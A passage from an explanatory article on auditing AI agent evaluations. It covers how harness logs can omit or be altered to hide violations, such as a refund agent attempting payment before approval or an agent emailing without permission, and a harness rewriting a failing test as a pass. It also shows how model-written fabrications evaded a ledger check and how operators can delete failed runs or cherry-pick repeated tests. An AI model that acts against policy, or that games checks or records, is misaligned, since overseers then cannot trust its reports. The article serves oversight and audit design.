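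The study also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework writes that log too. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard, although it gave one of them partial credit. People checked a sample of the study's other findings about the frameworks, but not this one.

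A record can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also omits from the record replies that contain an invalid argument. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, and one or both gaps appeared in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

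Such a gap could hide a policy violation. Suppose the refund agent requests approval and attempts the payment in the same reply, and the harness rejects the whole reply. The agent then sends the approval request alone and waits. A grader that counts forbidden attempts would find none in the record, although the agent had tried to pay before getting approval.

Most of the study's 365 unaltered records were sound, but the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader with only the record couldn't tell whether it was one of the 33.

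### Whether a careful reader would notice

In the main experiment, five harnesses ran 14 coding tasks. Dai and colleagues then altered 115 of the records by removing, changing or adding a single item in each. They used only alterations careful enough that a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three models and a panel of volunteers then read the copies one at a time.

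| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Sonnet raised the fewest false alarms but missed half the alterations. The volunteers weren't professional auditors, who might do better.

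Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked Sonnet directly whether a record was faithful, it rejected seven of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also five of 13 faithful ones.

The same three models named the fault in the code in 74 to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. So a harness log is useful for repairs even if nobody can verify it. When asked which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, all three models overstated the share, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

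### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a system outside the harness that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues used one that records at the two points a harness can't avoid. One program, between the harness and the model, logged every request and reply, and another logged every process started and every file changed. They call the combined log the ledger.

Code then compared the ledger with the harness's record, counting items missing from the record as omissions and items found only in the record as inventions or changes. It found every falsehood in the 28 deliberately false records.

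The strictest test used runs with GPT-5.5, a model from a third company. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before these records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of the 84, but those were real gaps left by SWE-agent. The comparison also flagged every clean record that the researchers compared with another run's ledger, which shows that the rules were strict enough to flag mismatches.

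The comparison was less accurate on an earlier set of records in five formats. It caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions specified in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. Adding exemptions after reading the records reduced the false alarms to one. An operator should therefore expect to tune the comparison to its own log format and then test it on fresh runs.

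The researchers also tried to defeat their own system by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line fix, which lets each ledger entry support only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

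In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. The process log revealed all 11 such cases because it had stored the failed test's exit code. The airline therefore needs a record from the payment system itself as well as a log of the agent's conversation.

The method can't check prompts that the harness writes, and it detects a false final tool output only if that output conflicts with how the process ended. The study covers coding tasks of up to seven minutes, run by one operator. It assumes that this operator is honest, since whoever controls the ledger could rewrite it. The model's supplier can check the ledger against its own stored copies, which matched byte for byte for all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. If no outsider keeps a copy, the ledger shows only that two of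 the operator's own records agree.

### One email claim, five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show what a second writer adds. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. The narrower, auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission before the agent sends the email. The permission must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, so that nobody can swap the file.

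The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server logs permissions, and a mail gateway logs every external delivery. The verdict depends on which of these logs the auditor has.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email anyone | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| B | A person approves a permission at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivers the email at 10:02:15; recipient and attachment match in all three logs | This email complied, but the claim also covers the others |
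| C | The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window; the gateway delivered the email; the complete permission log has no permission for it | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no permission, and the permission log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable, because someone else may have used the account |

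In state C, the authorisation server never issued the permission that the policy requires. A casual reviewer would miss this because, according to the agent's log, a user clicked "confirm". The finding does not establish whether the user meant to send the email.

In state E, every signature and hash in the agent's log is valid, but the auditor can tell that an email is missing only by checking the gateway's list. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could have determined who sent the fourth email.

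### What it takes to support a claim

Based on this case, the evidence has to cover every action, tie each approval to the exact action approved, and show that the log is both complete and unaltered.

Coverage comes first because an agent that skips an entry leaves a log that looks normal. The proof by Zhao and colleagues compares two firms with identical agent logs, in which every email has a valid permission. One firm's log is complete, but the other firm's agent also sent an email without permission and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only the agent's log has to give both firms the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second firm and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

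For the same reason, an intact log may be incomplete. The dishonest firm can sign its log, chain the entries and send checkpoints to an outsider, and the log will still verify because the missing email was never entered in it.

The condition on approvals matters because agents often record their own approvals. If the refund agent logs "supervisor approved", the airline can't tell from that entry whether a supervisor did. The approval system should write the entry itself and include the booking and the amount, because otherwise an approval for one refund could be used for another. A person can approve a specified batch of actions instead of clicking for each one. Zhao and colleagues think batch approvals can be checked and may make people less likely to click automatically.

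Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the payment and approval logs are sound, the 14:05 payment alone refutes the airline's October claim, no matter how many other refunds complied. But no number of compliant refunds in the harness's log can prove that the log contains every refund. Supporting the claim requires an independent log that would contain any violating refund.

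Even the payment log may not be enough. If the agent can also compensate customers with vouchers from another system, the log will miss them. The proofs also assume that the independent writer is accurate and outside the audited team's control. At the airline, finance runs the payment log, which protects against the agent's team but not against the airline's management. A customer who distrusts the whole company would want the bank's record of the refunds.

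### How an operator can hide bad runs

In an evaluation, the missing entry can be a whole run. In the earlier example, the airline's agent passed 270 of 300 runs, short of the 92% pass mark. If someone deletes seven failed runs, the pass rate rises to 92.2%. The other 293 traces are genuine, and a seal applied after the deletion will verify.

The airline can also inflate the pass rate without deleting individual runs, by repeating the whole test and reporting only the best result. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% has about a 14% chance of reaching 92% in a test of 300 runs. If the airline runs the test five times, the chance that the best result reaches 92% rises to about 54%.

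Choosing the best attempt at each task distorts the result even more. An agent that passes a given task half the time has a 97% chance of passing it at least once in five tries. Sediqin and colleagues point out that a recorded pass looks the same whether the agent succeeds once in five attempts or every time.

A team may report selectively without deliberate fraud if it regards its early tests as rehearsals and only the good one as the real evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to AI studies, with the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the favourable one.

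### Registering runs and storing them elsewhere

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan, or giving it to an outsider, before the test. The reporting guidance in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) already includes an item on whether developers made a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan before building the evaluation. But AI research venues did not require preregistration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

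Registering a plan exposes later changes to it, but not earlier trial runs that the operator never mentioned. One reasonable objection is that registration therefore makes little difference for AI experiments, because if a trial takes a dollar and 30 seconds, researchers can run many and register the one they like. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reasonably replies that cheap trials make registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how often people try again.

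The airline should therefore register the individual runs as well as the plan.

1. The airline freezes the agent and sends an outside party the agent's version, the graders, the number of runs and the decision rule.
2. The outside party draws the test cases from a pool that the airline's team hasn't seen and numbers the runs from 1 to 300.
3. The harness reports the start of each run to the outside party before the agent does anything.
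4. When the run ends, the harness sends the full encrypted trace, the end state and the grade to storage from which the airline can't delete.
5. The auditor accounts for all 300 numbers and compares the traces with the model supplier's record of calls.

If the airline didn't have to report the start of a run, it could stop one that was going badly and claim it never happened. Storing the full trace matters because a hash alone would prove that a lost trace had existed, but not what was in it. Choosing the cases after the freeze makes secret rehearsals less useful. The supplier's records might reveal them, unless the airline used another account.

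Two studies committed to parts of their evaluation in advance. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, fixed the data, scoring rules and stopping criteria before its formal test. It also limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and report that 45 held as written, and readers know about the other 14 only because of the register.

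### Evaluation inside attested hardware

Even a registered operator could test a different model from the one it names, or alter the grading program. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change through software. The processor can also sign a statement containing the program's hash, called an attestation, which outsiders can use to check which program ran.

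In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this to test a model without either side having to reveal its secrets.

1. The protected area starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that covers both.
2. The model's developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests.
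3. The software runs the tests. The hardware signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
4. The software publishes the signed result in a public log.
5. A later user can check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested.

The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them.

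In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) instead puts an auditor model inside the protected area. An outsider asks it true-or-false questions about private files, and it can reply only true, false, unsure or error. The auditor and the owner of the files each keep the same hash chain of their exchanges and sign it at every step, so neither can rewrite the history alone. With a limit of 40 questions, the answers can leak at most 80 bits of information. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. An airline could use something similar to let an insurer ask whether any trace shows a payment made before it was approved. But the owner chooses which files to supply and computes the first hash from them, so the hash chain would not reveal that a trace had been left out.

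### What attested evaluation costs

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). In their price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 matches the prices for an ordinary processor without the protection. Limited memory also forced them to compress the model. The compressed model's accuracy on one benchmark was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

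Newer GPUs support protected execution themselves, which has sharply reduced the performance loss. Estimates still vary widely with the hardware and software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3% in a well-configured system and 30 to 40% with standard software. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, but each comparison used the same machine with the protection on and off. On an older H100, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that two small models produced 18 and 21% more text per second without the protection. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an overhead of 35 to 63% on an H200. The overhead shrank as the system handled more requests at once.

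For a test of 300 runs, even a 60% loss of speed would probably cost less than the staff time for setup. The bigger obstacle is that the airline rents its model. It can put its harness and graders in a protected area, but only the supplier can do the same for the model.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation can fail if the attacker has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a device between a computer's memory and its circuit board. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that an attacker with this access can steal secrets and, on some processors, forge the signed statements. Sakurai does not expect a robust hardware fix soon, and proposes that the organisation hosting a machine sign a certificate for its processor. Checking the certificate adds about five milliseconds. So an airline shouldn't run an attested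 evaluation on its own server, because it would have physical access to the machine. It should rent a machine from a host that the auditor trusts, and the auditor should verify where that machine is.

An attested record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses that had to exclude 82 because its program might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the program had stopped at exactly its limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The hash of such a fragment is correct, and hardware could attest to it, but it isn't evidence about the whole page. An agent's trace can also break off at a length limit, so the statement of scope that Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for also has to record whether the observation finished.

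Attestation also doesn't stop an operator from repeating a test. The operator usually controls the machine's network connection and could cut it before a bad result reaches the public log, so the run should appear in the log when it starts. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block the service from their analysis, and their prototype tested a model on fixed text prompts. An agent's tools may run outside the protected area, where someone could still falsify what they return.

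### When a plain log will do

How much protection the records need depends on who has to believe them and what that person could lose.

| Use of the result | Sufficient records |
|---|---|
| The builders look for faults to repair | The harness's plain log |
| The airline's management decides whether to launch the agent | The harness's log, compared with payment and approval logs that other teams control |
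| Customers or an insurer rely on the published result | The same logs with outside checkpoints, plus registered runs and outside storage |
| The agent could cause severe harm, or the parties have to keep models or tests secret from each other | Attested evaluation on a machine that neither the operator nor its staff can reach |

This roughly follows the provisional levels that Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest for low-risk, high-risk and safety-critical agents. A plain log is enough for the builders because they have little reason to deceive themselves and can rerun a case if the log looks wrong.

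If the budget is limited, the airline should add a second writer before it pays for a more elaborate seal. The payment system already exists, so the extra work is mostly adding a shared transaction number and writing code to compare the logs. In *Hearsay*, the ledger and its checks took about 230 lines of code plus a short rule for each log format. Outside checkpoints are also cheap enough to add early.

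The airline should seal only the records that support a verdict, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend, because sealing everything encourages it to keep personal data longer. It can also build the chain from hashes of customers' messages instead of the messages themselves, so that it can delete the messages on schedule without breaking the chain.

Attested hardware would add little to the airline's claim about live refunds. That claim depends on when the money left and when the supervisor approved the refund, and the bank and the approval system can establish both. The hardware would be worth the expense if the airline wanted to prove to a competitor or a regulator that a particular secret model had passed a particular secret test, which no payment log could show.
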